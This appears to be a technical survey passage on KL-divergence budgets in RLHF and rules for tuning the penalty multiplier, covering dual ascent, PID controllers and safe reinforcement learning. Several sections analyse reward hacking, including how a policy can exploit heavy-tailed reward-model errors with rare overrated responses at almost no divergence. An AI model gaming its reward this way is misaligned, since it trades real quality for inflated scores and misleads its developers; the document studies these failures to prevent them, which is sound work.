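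For models that use tools over many turns, researchers have shifted their attention from the starting model to the copy that generates the samples. According to Lambert, the recipes for GLM-5 and Kimi K3 have no penalty toward a reference policy. In work on a computer terminal agent, Lambert and colleagues found that a small KL penalty made training collapse less severe but lowered the reward, and they left it out. Instability increased beyond 10 turns and was absent below five. They attribute the instability to drift between the policy being trained and the one generating the samples, which a budget on divergence from the starting model doesn't measure.

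Published budgets are therefore hard to compare. The KL of 250 in the early summarization experiments was a total per summary, measured from a fixed model. LoGRA's 0.0002 is an average per token, measured from the previous policy and in the opposite direction. The first number is more than a million times the second, but that ratio can't be used to tell which model drifted further.

### What fits inside an average

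Even when all these choices are fixed, an average budget lets a few prompts account for most of the drift, as the earlier two-prompt example showed. Drift can also be concentrated in a few responses to the same prompt. If a policy gives a share α of its probability to a response that had a much smaller probability q under the reference policy, and otherwise behaves as before, the divergence is approximately

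α · log(α / q)

Suppose the reference model gives a particular response with probability 10⁻⁴⁰. A policy that gives this response one time in a hundred, and otherwise matches the reference model, has a KL divergence from it of only 0.87 nats. Whether this increases the policy's reward depends on how the reward model scores the response.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that no KL budget is small enough to prevent reward hacking when the learned reward has certain heavy-tailed errors. The error is the difference between the learned reward and the true value of a response. It is heavy-tailed if the chance that it exceeds t eventually falls more slowly than e^(−at) for every positive a, which makes extreme errors more likely than they would be under a normal distribution.

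Suppose the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c, then raise the total probability of all responses with rewards above t to c/t. Scale the other responses down to make room, keeping proportions the same within each group. The boosted responses each earn more than t, so they add at least about c to the average reward. If P(t) is the original probability of a reward above t, the divergence is approximately

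(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(t) )

For a heavy tail, −log P(t) grows more slowly than t, so this divergence approaches zero as t increases. The example below uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, P(t) = t⁻³, with a light one, P(t) = e⁻ᵗ.

| Threshold t | Share of responses above t | KL with the heavy tail (nats) | KL with the light tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
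| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

In every row, the average reward rises by about 10 or more. When the tail is heavy, the policy can get this gain with almost no divergence because it needs to give extreme responses only very rarely.

If the true value is light-tailed, a second theorem shows that its average must approach that of the reference policy as the divergence approaches zero. The learned reward can then be arbitrarily high while the responses are, on average, no better than the reference policy's. The dual problem also breaks down, because with a heavy-tailed reward the normalizing constant Z_β(x) is infinite for every β. There is then no optimal policy for any given budget, and no correct β for a feedback rule to find.

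The theorem proves only that such policies exist; training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary fixed penalty, reward and divergence would more likely both grow, which leaves room for true value to grow too. They are more pessimistic about capping the divergence or steering it toward a target, as Ziegler and colleagues did. Once the divergence can't rise, a policy can get more reward by making its rare exploits more extreme and compensating with some loss of quality elsewhere. They think true value would then probably end up near its starting level. Their argument relies on a toy model, but it identifies a case in which a divergence budget could be worse than a fixed β.

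Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models have such tails, using two models with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each model, and used the larger one to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The score distributions looked approximately normal, except for the larger model's scores on random tokens, where the evidence was ambiguous.

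They also searched for token sequences that the larger model would overrate. A policy that used the best sequence 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in average reward. Ordinary selection of good responses could gain much more with the same divergence. Both reward models are small by current standards, the search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, and a light-tailed reward suggests, but does not prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

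Light-tailed errors don't guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of true value, and true value has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty makes average true value grow without limit. Experiments contradict this prediction by showing overoptimization, and they suspect the reason is that the errors are not independent of true value. For instance, a reward model that overrates long answers makes errors that depend on answer length.

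### Charging more for rare responses

The heavy-tailed construction works because KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of how much more likely a response has become. Chi-squared divergence grows with the ratio itself:

χ²(π ‖ π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] − 1

In the heavy-tailed example, chi-squared divergence rises from about 10⁴ to 10⁵ and then 10⁸ as the threshold goes up, while KL falls toward zero. A limit on chi-squared divergence would rule these policies out. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average reward can rise by at most √χ² times the standard deviation of the reward under the reference policy. Limiting χ² therefore bounds the gain whenever that standard deviation is finite.

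Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, connect this divergence to true reward. They assume only that the learned and true rewards have a correlation ρ over the reference policy's responses. If both gains are measured in standard deviations, then

true gain ≥ ( learned gain − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²) ) / ρ

If the learned and true rewards have a correlation of 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25, a learned gain of 0.5 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.25, while a learned gain of 0.3 guarantees none. The bound also suggests a penalty coefficient, √(1 − ρ²) times the standard deviation of the learned reward, which adjusts automatically when the reward changes scale. But a developer would have to know the correlation to use either, and nobody can fully measure the true reward.

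Their language model experiment used a small reward model for training and a larger one to supply the gold score, a trusted measure of quality. The median gold score was 16.94 with a chi-squared penalty and 16.81 with a KL penalty, each at its best coefficient. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered the score to 9.16. With only five runs per setting and a standard deviation of 0.27 across the KL runs, the difference between the two penalties could be due to chance. Chi-squared results varied less between runs and seemed to stay good over a wider range of coefficients, which matters more for tuning.

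Tang and colleagues show that a reward model's average error on the new policy's responses is at most its root-mean-square error on its training distribution times √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy from that distribution. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) uses a chi-squared penalty to cancel an error term of the same form. The penalty still needs a coefficient, β, chosen to balance excessive caution against overoptimization.

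For heavier tails, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) use Rényi divergence in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. This family of divergences includes KL as the limit at order 1 and log(1 + χ²) at order 2. They prove that a budget on Rényi divergence of order above 1 keeps the reward finite for tails that shrink like exp(−t^θ), including the heavy-tailed case where θ is below 1. That class excludes power laws such as t⁻³. In their experiments with artificially heavy-tailed rewards and with attacks on the reward model, higher-order Rényi divergences reduced the inflation of extreme rewards and kept the learned reward closer to the gold score than KL did.

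These guarantees are useful only when the policy stays close to its reference. Rényi divergence never decreases with its order, so log(1 + χ²) is at least as large as the KL divergence. A policy 30 nats from its reference therefore has a chi-squared divergence of at least 10¹³. The bound then multiplies the reward error by √(1 + χ²), which is more than three million, and becomes vacuous. Chi-squared divergence is also hard to estimate, because a few responses with very large probability ratios dominate the sample average.

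### Limiting where the policy goes

KL and chi-squared divergence both measure distance from the reference policy, but the reward model may be reliable far from that policy and unreliable close to it. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) instead measure whether a response resembles the reward model's training data. They train a model to predict the next token in those data and call a response unsupported if it contains a token that this model rules out.

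The reward model agreed with a stronger one on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses, but on only 58.1% of pairs with unsupported responses, which is not much better than chance. The algorithm assigns the lowest possible value to unsupported tokens and leaves the values of other tokens unchanged, so the policy can move far from its starting point as long as it keeps to supported tokens. This reduced overoptimization more than the alternatives tested, including a KL penalty.

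A neural network almost never assigns a token a probability of exactly zero, so in practice someone must choose a cutoff, which is another setting to tune. The reward model was also wrong on about a quarter of the supported pairs, and this method does not address those errors.

### Constraining a whole distribution

Another option is to constrain harm directly. In safe RLHF, a second learned model gives each response a harmfulness score, called its cost, and training keeps the expected cost below a limit. *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) replaces that limit with a comparison between the policy's whole cost distribution and the reference policy's. Ideally, the policy's cost is no higher than the reference policy's at any quantile, a condition called first-order stochastic dominance.

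This condition is too strict to optimize directly, so they add up the improvements across quantiles and require the total to reach a minimum. Dual ascent adjusts the constraint's multiplier, raising it when training violates the constraint and lowering it when there is slack. The KL penalty's coefficient β stays fixed. In tests on prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the resulting models were less harmful than those from ordinary safe RLHF and about as helpful, including on prompts from outside the training data.

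The total counts only improvements, so meeting the requirement does not prove dominance, as Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the reference policy's costs in four equal groups of responses are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the new policy's are 0, 0, 0 and 10. The measured improvement averages 1.5, even though the cost of the worst quarter has risen from 4 to 10 and the mean cost is still 2.5. Giving more weight to the upper quantiles helps. With all the weight on the worst quarter, the measured improvement here is zero.

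A developer could apply the same idea to divergence by limiting its upper quantiles across prompts, which would expose concentrated drift that an average hides. However, estimating those quantiles takes more data than estimating an average. The worst 1% of a batch of 512 responses is only about five responses, so a multiplier updated from them after each batch would mostly respond to sampling noise.

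## Rules for adjusting the multiplier

A feedback rule computes the β for the next batch from the current β and the divergence measured on the latest batch. The rules differ mainly in how they use past measurements, which largely determines whether the divergence settles at the budget or oscillates around it. In the formulas below, KL_t is the measured divergence at batch t and e_t = KL_t − δ is the error, which is negative when the policy is under budget.

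### Doubling and halving

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, described a simple rule alongside the clipped form of PPO that became standard. After each policy update, the code measures d, the KL divergence between the policies before and after the update, and compares it with a target d_targ:

- if d > 1.5 · d_targ, double β
- if d < d_targ / 1.5, halve β

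Otherwise β stays the same. The constants 1.5 and 2 were chosen heuristically, and the algorithm was reportedly not very sensitive to them. The starting β hardly mattered either, because the rule corrected it quickly.

Such large corrections can work because this divergence starts from zero at every update, so a new β takes full effect by the next measurement. They are still coarse. For small, fully optimized updates, d is proportional to 1/β², so doubling β cuts d to a quarter. If d were 1.6 times the target, the rule would double β, and the next update would have a d of 0.4 times the target. The rule would then halve β, and the cycle would repeat. Real updates are only partly optimized, and their d changes less when β changes.

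On seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled from 0 (a random policy) to 1 (the best result), the adaptive rule scored between 0.68 and 0.74 for targets from 0.003 to 0.03 nats. Fixed coefficients from 0.3 to 10 scored between 0.62 and 0.72, so adapting β gained little here. Clipping scored higher than both, at 0.82. *Beyond Importance Sampling* (2026) still uses the adaptive rule, with a target of 0.02 and β kept between 0.01 and 5.

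### A percentage change per batch

Drift from a fixed reference policy builds up over many updates, so a rule that controls it has to be gentler. Ziegler and colleagues wanted runs with different random seeds to end at comparable divergences, and used

u_t = clip( (KL_t − δ)/δ, −0.2, 0.2 )

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + 0.1 · u_t)

The first line expresses the error as a fraction of the target and limits it to 20% either way. The second changes β by a tenth of that fraction, so β can change by at most 2% per batch and needs at least 35 batches to double. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) reused the rule with a gain of 0.2 instead of 0.1, which raises the maximum change to 4% per batch.

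Ziegler and colleagues called this a "log-space proportional controller", but taking logarithms shows that it accumulates error. For changes this small, log(1 + 0.1u) is within about 1% of 0.1u, so after T batches

log β_T ≈ log β_0 + 0.1 · (u_0 + u_1 + … + u_{T−1})

Each update changes log β in proportion to the current error, so log β depends on the sum of all errors so far. Control engineers call this integral control. A proportional controller would set log β from the current error alone and return it to a baseline as soon as the error reached zero.

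The sum matters most at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy and the divergence is zero. The clipped error is −0.2, and β falls by 2% per batch until the divergence reaches 80% of the target. If that takes 100 batches, β drops to 13% of its starting value, and the policy reaches its divergence budget with little penalty to slow it down. The clip also limits the recovery, because β rises no faster when the divergence is twice the target than when it is 1.2 times the target.

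*PowerGenie* (2026), which trains a model to design power converter circuits, multiplies β by exp(α · (KL − target)). It calls this proportional control, although the sum of errors again determines log β.

### Dual ascent

Dual ascent adds the error to β directly:

β_{t+1} = max( 0, β_t + K · e_t )

This update is gradient descent on the dual function g(β), whose slope is δ − KL(β). It is called dual ascent because, by convention, the multiplier is chosen to maximize the Lagrangian. In practice the step is approximate, because the slope formula uses the divergence of π_β, the best policy for the current β, but the code measures the divergence of a policy still in training.

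The step size K also has units, reward per nat squared. If a developer multiplies all rewards by ten, K must also be ten times larger for β to reach its new value in the same number of batches. With a budget, the developer no longer has to match β to the reward scale by hand, but dual ascent still requires matching K to it. The percentage rule of Ziegler and colleagues avoids this because a 2% change in β has the same relative effect at any reward scale.

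### Solving for the multiplier on each batch

Some robotics algorithms find the multiplier from the dual function before they update the policy. Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018), in *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, introduced the best known of these, usually shortened to MPO. Like relative entropy policy search, MPO limits the KL divergence of each step to ε. Each iteration has four steps:

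1. Draw several actions from the current policy in each sampled situation, and score them with Q, a learned estimate of future reward.
2. Find the temperature η that minimizes the dual function on those scores. This function has the same form as g(β), with η for β and ε for δ.
3. Weight each action in proportion to exp(Q/η).
4. Train the network to imitate the weighted actions, under a second KL limit on how far the network itself may move.

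*Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) shows that in this kind of algorithm the slope of the dual with respect to the temperature is again the KL limit minus the KL of the weighted distribution. But the code calculates that KL from the weights, without waiting for the network to be updated. The multiplier is therefore not adjusted using a slowly changing measurement, which removes the main cause of oscillation from the search for η. Step 4 can still miss its target, so it has its own limit.

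The search for the multiplier usually takes gradient steps, as in *V-MPO* (2019), which learns the temperature as the multiplier on a KL bound. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation from Suboptimal Experts* (2020) sets the initial temperature to the average spread of the Q-values and multiplies the gradient by the current temperature. Each step then changes the temperature roughly in proportion to its current value, so the search works at any reward scale.

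A developer could apply the same idea to a language model by scoring many responses to each prompt, but only for small budgets. Reweighting N responses can produce a divergence of at most ln N nats from the sampled distribution, so 16 responses allow at most 2.8 nats. A budget of 10 nats would need at least 22,000 responses per prompt. The approach is therefore better for limiting each step from the previous policy than for limiting total drift from a fixed reference.

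### Why accumulated error oscillates

Platt and Barr, in *Constrained Differential Optimization*, analyzed dual ascent in 1988, in continuous time. To minimize f(x) subject to g(x) = 0, they let x move downhill on the Lagrangian while the multiplier accumulates the violation. With a step size α on the multiplier, their equations are

dx/dt = −∇f − λ∇g

dλ/dt = αg

Differentiating the first equation and substituting the second removes the rate of change of λ:

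d²x/dt² + A · dx/dt + αg∇g = 0,  where A = ∇²f + λ∇²g

This is the equation of a mass on a spring with friction. The last term on the left pulls x toward the constraint, more strongly the further away x is, and A supplies the friction. x is still moving when it reaches the constraint, so it can pass through and swing back. The system's energy is ½|dx/dt|² + ½αg², and friction removes energy at a rate set by A. If A is positive definite and x stays bounded, the swings die out and x ends at a solution that satisfies the constraint.

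Raising α strengthens the restoring force without adding damping. Platt and Barr found that as the constraint gets stronger, x starts to oscillate around it with decreasing amplitude. As the constraint gets stronger still, the oscillations get faster and convergence takes longer. In one of their examples, recovering a coded message from a noisy signal, the objective was linear and the oscillations did not die out. Adding a quadratic penalty, ½cg², damped them, and any c from 0.02 to 2 was enough.

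Preference optimization resembles that example. Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so when those probabilities are the variables, ∇²f is zero and all the friction comes from β times the curvature of the KL divergence. A rule that drives β toward zero early in training also removes most of the friction. In a real network, the reward also has curvature in the parameters, which can increase or reduce the friction.

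### A model of the delay

A simpler model gives thresholds for the step size. Suppose that for a fixed β, the policy would eventually settle at a divergence of c − sβ, so the equilibrium falls by s nats per unit of multiplier. In each batch the measured KL moves a fraction a of the way toward that equilibrium, while dual ascent adjusts β:

KL_{t+1} = KL_t + a · (c − sβ_t − KL_t)

β_{t+1} = β_t + K · (KL_t − δ)

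Let β* = (c − δ)/s be the multiplier that holds the divergence at the budget, and b_t = β_t − β*. Then

e_{t+1} = (1 − a)e_t − as·b_t

b_{t+1} = b_t + K·e_t

Using the first equation to eliminate b gives

e_{t+2} − (2 − a)e_{t+1} + (1 − a + asK)e_t = 0

The solutions are combinations of powers z^t, where z solves z² − (2 − a)z + (1 − a + asK) = 0. They oscillate when the roots are complex, which requires (2 − a)² < 4(1 − a + asK). This simplifies to

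K > a/(4s)

The squared size of complex roots is 1 − a + asK. It exceeds 1, so that each swing is larger than the last, when

K > 1/s

With a slow policy (small a), oscillation begins at a lower gain because β keeps changing while the policy is still responding to earlier values. The second threshold does not depend on a. It comes from updating β in discrete steps based on the previous measurement. The continuous form of this model always settles, so it has no such threshold.

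The order of the updates therefore affects stability. If the code updates β first and uses the new value for the policy update on the same batch, the gain above which the model with a = 0.1 diverges rises from 1/s to 38/s, although oscillation starts at almost the same gain as before. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (Sohrabi, Ramirez and colleagues, 2024) recommends this alternating order, which requires no extra computation.

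The model also applies to the percentage rule. Near the target, that rule changes β by 0.1 · β · e/δ, so K is 0.1β/δ, and sK is 0.1 times the percentage by which the equilibrium divergence falls when β rises by 1%. Under the earlier approximation of normally distributed rewards, divergence is proportional to 1/β², so it falls by about 2% and sK is 0.2 for any reward scale and any budget. The rule would oscillate unless the policy closed at least 80% of the gap in every batch. The oscillations would shrink, however, and would grow only if the rule's gain were raised from 0.1 to above 0.5. The clip slows the rule further when errors are large.

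### Adding proportional and derivative terms

Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, recognized dual ascent as integral control and added the other two terms of PID control. They wrote their rule for a limit on cost, such as a robot's collisions. With KL in place of cost, their Algorithm 2 computes the following at each iteration:

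1. the error, e = KL − δ
2. the rise since the last measurement, r = max(0, KL − KL_prev)
3. the accumulated error, I = max(0, I + e)
4. the multiplier, β = max(0, K_P·e + K_I·I + K_D·r)

I starts at zero. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers dual ascent, apart from the starting value.

The proportional term raises β as soon as the divergence exceeds the budget and lowers it as soon as the divergence falls back. In Platt and Barr's equation, it adds K_P∇g∇gᵀ to A, and this addition damps movement toward or away from the constraint. The quadratic penalty adds the same kind of damping, but it also adds a term that can be negative.

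For the delay model, let β_t = I_t + P·e_t and I_{t+1} = I_t + K·e_t. Substituting this gives the same equation as before with a(1 + sP) in place of a, except in the product asK. The condition for oscillation becomes

K > a(1 + sP)²/(4s)

and the condition for divergence becomes K > (1 + sP)/s. (Algorithm 2 adds the current error to the sum before using it, which is equivalent to raising P by K.)

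This example uses invented numbers, with a budget of 6 nats, an equilibrium divergence of 16 − 100β nats, and a policy that closes 10% of the gap to equilibrium per batch. The correct β is therefore 0.1. Dual ascent oscillates when K is above 0.00025 and diverges when K is above 0.01. The simulation below uses K = 0.001, first alone and then with P = 0.01, which raises the oscillation threshold to exactly 0.001. Training starts at the reference policy, and the accumulated part of β starts at 0.1.

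| Batch | KL, dual ascent | β, dual ascent | KL with P added | β with P added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.100 | 0.00 | 0.040 |
| 10 | 5.40 | 0.066 | 6.23 | 0.079 |
| 20 | 7.88 | 0.074 | 6.89 | 0.093 |
| 30 | 7.67 | 0.093 | 6.59 | 0.097 |
| 40 | 6.55 | 0.105 | 6.31 | 0.099 |
| 60 | 5.61 | 0.103 | 6.06 | 0.100 |

Dual ascent starts with exactly the right β but lowers it to 0.065 by batch 12 because the policy is under budget. The divergence then peaks at 8.0 nats, a third over budget, before falling below the limit. With the proportional term, the divergence peaks at 6.9 nats and doesn't fall below the limit afterward. It still overshoots because the policy was under budget for the first nine batches, which lowered the accumulated part of β.

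The proportional gain, P, also has an upper limit. In this example, if P were above about 0.19, the divergence would alternate above and below the budget from batch to batch, by more each time. The proportional term also cannot work alone, because it produces no penalty when the error is zero. With P = 0.01 and no accumulated error, the divergence would settle at 11 nats.

The derivative term responds to a rising divergence before it reaches the budget. Stooke and colleagues' version ignores decreases in divergence, so it never slows a return to the budget. Their analysis shows that the term acts like extra mass, weakening the existing friction and the pull toward the constraint, and they warn that it may be prone to instability. In a continuous version of the delay model, a derivative gain D that responds to both increases and decreases divides the oscillation threshold by 1 + asD. The derivative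 term can reduce the first overshoot, but it does not replace the proportional term.

### The νPI rule

The rule that Sohrabi and colleagues propose, νPI, drops the derivative term and smooths the error used in the proportional term:

ξ_t = νξ_{t−1} + (1 − ν)e_t

β_{t+1} = β_0 + κ_p·ξ_t + κ_i·(e_0 + … + e_t)

β therefore changes by κ_i·e_t + κ_p·(ξ_t − ξ_{t−1}) from one batch to the next, and the code sets β to zero if the update would make it negative. Suppose the divergence was 2 nats over budget and is now 1 nat over. With κ_i = 0.001, κ_p = 0.01 and no smoothing, dual ascent would raise β by 0.001, whereas νPI lowers it by 0.009 because the divergence is already falling.

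This form also explains why momentum, which speeds up ordinary training, makes multipliers less stable. Sohrabi and colleagues proved that the two standard momentum methods are special cases of νPI. For example, a step size of 0.01 with the basic form of momentum at 0.9 corresponds to κ_i = 0.1, ν = 0.9 and κ_p = −0.9. The negative κ_p reduces damping because it raises the multiplier faster when the violation is shrinking and more slowly when it is growing. Updating β with the same optimizer as the network's weights may therefore make the oscillation worse.

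They tested the rule on image classifiers that had to keep at most 30% of the channels in each layer. Dual ascent overshot, leaving layers between 5 and 28 percentage points below the limit. With νPI, every layer ended between 1.7 points below the limit and 0.1 above it, and test accuracy rose from 84.1% to 86.2%. Increasing κ_p steadily reduced the overshoot until the network no longer reached the limit in time, so a developer can tune κ_p by bisection. To tune both gains, they suggest fixing a large κ_p and then trying several values of κ_i around a step size that suits dual ascent.

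This evidence comes from a constraint with no sampling error. In a fairness task with noisier training, νPI gave unstable multipliers without smoothing and needed ν = 0.99 to beat dual ascent. KL estimates from sampled responses are also noisy.

### PID on a percentage scale

Some language model training code combines PID control with percentage changes. Hollinsworth and colleagues used a PID controller to hold KL at 0.15 across model sizes, and *Pixelis* (2026), which trains a model to reason about images, publishes its full rule for the same target, measured per token:

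v_t = K_d·(KL_t − KL_{t−1}) + K_i·I_t + K_p·e_t

β_{t+1} = β_t · (1 + v_t)

Here I_t is the accumulated error, limited to ±5, and the code keeps β between 0.001 and 100. Because the rule multiplies the previous β, log β sums each term over time. The K_p term therefore acts as integral control, the K_i term as double-integral control, and the K_d term as proportional control. A developer who raises K_p to reduce oscillation, as the usual PID advice suggests, would make it worse.

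With the published gains of 0.30 for K_p and 0.05 for K_i, an error of 0.05 nats per token raises β by 1.5% per batch through K_p. If the error lasts for 100 batches, I_t reaches its limit of 5 and adds another 25% per batch. I_t keeps pushing β upward after the divergence falls below the target, until enough negative errors cancel it. Pixelis chose its gains to keep overshoot below 10% and found that the same values worked for two training methods on an 8-billion-parameter model. It advises retuning all three for other model sizes.

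### Safeguards and what they cost

Smoothing reduces noise but adds delay. A proportional gain of 0.01 turns a sampling error of 1 nat into a change of 0.01 in β, ten times the effect of an integral gain of 0.001. Stooke and colleagues averaged the error with a smoothing constant of 0.95, which cuts independent noise to 16% of its original size but means the measurements in the average are 19 iterations old on average. For the derivative term, they used a smoothing constant of 0.9 and took differences over 15 iterations. If the smoothing window is longer than the policy's response time, the proportional term responds too late to dampen the oscillation.

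Limiting the accumulated error prevents a long early phase over or under budget from dominating later updates. In Algorithm 2, the floor at zero keeps initial slack from building up a large negative sum. But if the limit is too tight, β cannot reach the value the budget requires. In the illustration, that value is 0.1, but capping the accumulated error at 5 nats with a gain of 0.001 would limit β to 0.005.

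*Conservative Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Safety Constraints* (2022) instead replaces the sum with a weighted average, because the sum grows quickly when the limit is tight and the first policy is unsafe. An average returns to zero when the error does, so it can't hold β at a positive value. The policy has to stay over its limit by β*/(K_P + K_I) to sustain the penalty. Dual restarts, which reset the multiplier to zero whenever the constraint is satisfied, have a similar weakness. Sohrabi and colleagues note that they fail when noise makes an active constraint look slack, and a binding KL budget is such a constraint.

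Floors and ceilings on β guard against a faulty measurement or a limit that training can't meet. A rule that multiplies β also needs a positive floor, because multiplication can't move β away from zero. But a floor keeps penalizing drift even when the budget is slack, and a ceiling below the correct β makes the budget unenforceable. Both bounds are in units of reward per nat, so a range that suits one reward model may exclude the right value for another.

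Dividing the whole objective by 1 + λ keeps a large multiplier from causing oversized policy updates. SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a safe reinforcement learning library, applies this division to each advantage. *CSPO* (2026) points out that the division preserves the gradient's direction and normalizes its size. At a multiplier of 9, though, the reward has a tenth of its original weight, so learning from reward slows. At the β values of 0.01 to 0.2 common in RLHF, the division has little effect.

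Gradient-norm scaling corrects for the reward scale. Stooke and colleagues multiply the constraint's gradient by the ratio of the two gradient lengths, ‖∇reward‖/‖∇constraint‖, so that a multiplier of 1 gives the reward and the constraint equal influence. In their robot tasks, this made learning curves nearly identical when rewards were scaled by 0.1, 1 and 10. However, the code has to compute the two gradients separately, and the learned multiplier no longer equals the reward gained per additional nat of KL. With a KL budget, the ratio is also undefined at the start of training, when the policy equals the reference policy, because KL is then at its minimum and its true gradient is zero. A developer would have to cap the ratio or switch on the scaling later.

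Updating the multiplier less often gives the policy time to respond. If the multiplier in the illustration were updated once every 20 batches, the policy would close 88% of the gap before the next update, and the gain could be almost nine times as large without causing oscillation. The rate of correction per batch, however, would be less than half the original. In the fairness task, Sohrabi and colleagues updated multipliers once per pass through the data, using an exact measurement of the constraint. Generating responses to every prompt to measure KL would take much more computation.

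Convergence proofs generally assume that the multiplier moves more slowly than the policy (Spoor, Serra-Gómez et al., 2025, *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*), but common software does the opposite. *Parametric Resonance in Primal-Dual Learning for Slowly Non-Stationary Constrained MDPs* (Baelde, 2026) reports default multiplier step sizes 117 to 167 times the policy's in three reference implementations. A fast multiplier creates the oscillating mode that the proofs exclude, although a slow one would leave violations uncorrected for a long time.

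Baelde also identifies a source of instability that slower smoothing would not remove. In these libraries, the policy update uses a learned estimate of the constraint, while the multiplier update uses a direct measurement. If the environment changes in a regular cycle and the estimate and measurement respond differently, oscillations can grow. Using the same estimate for both updates prevents this, but the policy then misses its limit by the estimator's bias. Training with k3 in the loss and k1 in the feedback rule creates a similar mismatch, although shuffled prompts make a regular cycle unlikely.

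### How many settings remain

The table counts what a developer must choose in addition to the budget or target.

| Rule | Settings | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty, no budget | β | 1 |
| Dual ascent | step size, starting β | 2 |
| Doubling and halving | width of the band, factor, starting β | 3 |
| Ziegler and colleagues | gain, clip, starting β | 3 |
| MPO temperature, by gradient steps | step size, steps per batch, starting temperature | 3 |
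| PID, Algorithm 2 | three gains | 3 |
| νPI | two gains, smoothing, starting β | 4 |
| PID with the smoothing of Stooke and colleagues | three gains, two smoothing constants, derivative delay | 6 |
| *Pixelis* | three gains, smoothing, limit on the sum, floor, ceiling, warm-up, starting β | 9 |

MPO also needs the second KL limit for its network update. The *Lagrange Multiplier* documentation page for OmniSafe, another safe reinforcement learning library, lists ten arguments for its PID class in addition to the cost limit.

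Feedback rules have at least as many settings as a fixed penalty, so the case for using one depends on how precisely a developer must choose them. For the starting value, this varies between methods. Schulman and colleagues found it unimportant for a rule that can double β at every update. But in *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (2024), which continues training from an already trained policy, a multiplier that starts too small fails to bring costs down, and one that starts too large blocks useful exploration.

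*Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) notes that a proportional gain causes oscillation when too high and slow correction when too low, and that a high derivative gain amplifies noise. Published values differ widely. Stooke and colleagues used proportional gains of 0.25 and 1 in their main robot experiments, while Spoor and colleagues used 0.0001 on similar tasks and found no update rule that was consistently best. Differences in how each code base scales costs may explain part of the difference in gains, but copying a gain from one code base to the other would not produce the same controller.

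The choice gets harder with several constraints, because each multiplier changes the policy on which the other constraints are measured. *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of integral gains, around 0.001, tracked the limits steadily in such a task. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) criticize both dual ascent and PID for delay and sensitivity to their parameters. They propose active disturbance rejection control, which estimates unmodeled influences on the constraint and compensates for them. Their framework includes dual ascent and PID as special cases, so it widens the choice of controllers, but the chosen controller must still be configured.

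## What safe reinforcement learning found about oscillation and violation

Most of the experiments on feedback rules come from safe reinforcement learning, where the multiplier sets the weight on a constrained quantity, such as a simulated robot's contacts with hazards. Researchers have measured how often oscillation appears, how much it reduces reward, and how much the remedies depend on their gain settings.

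### Constrained Markov decision processes

A Markov decision process describes an agent that repeatedly observes a state, chooses an action, earns a reward and moves to a new state with some probability. A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost at each step and a limit d on the total. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

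maximize J(π)  subject to  J_C(π) ≤ d

Safe reinforcement learning has the same form as the divergence budget problem, with cost in place of KL. But an agent can only learn which actions are costly by trying some of them. For a physical robot, those costs may be collisions or worn parts, and the damage remains after the policy improves. Stooke and colleagues therefore state a stricter version of the problem, in which every policy during training, not just the last one, should respect the limit.

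An agent that starts with random behavior will rarely manage this, so they measure how badly it fails by adding up the violations over all the policies π_0, π_1, … that training passes through:

max(0, J_C(π_0) − d) + max(0, J_C(π_1) − d) + …

With a limit of 25, four policies with costs of 60, 35, 15 and 25 have a total violation of 45. The third policy's slack doesn't offset the amounts by which the first two exceed the limit.

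### Oscillation in Safety Gym

Stooke and colleagues used Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot crosses an arena to reach goals or press buttons. The robot incurs a cost when it touches a hazard, and hazards often lie on the way to the goal, so reward and safety conflict. The robots ranged from a simple point to Doggo, which has four legs and 12 joints. A run of 40 million steps allowed about 3,000 multiplier updates. Ordinary PPO far exceeded every limit they tested, so the constraints were binding.

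Dual ascent oscillated, or overshot and settled slowly, in most of the tasks. The multiplier lagged the cost by a quarter of a cycle, which is typical of integral control. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is over the limit, so it peaks just as the cost falls back through the limit and then pushes the cost too low.

Experiments on DoggoGoal2, one of the harder tasks, varied the integral gain over several orders of magnitude, including values from 0.0001 to 0.1. As the gain rose, the swings in cost became smaller and faster and eventually disappeared, but the robot earned less reward at high gains.

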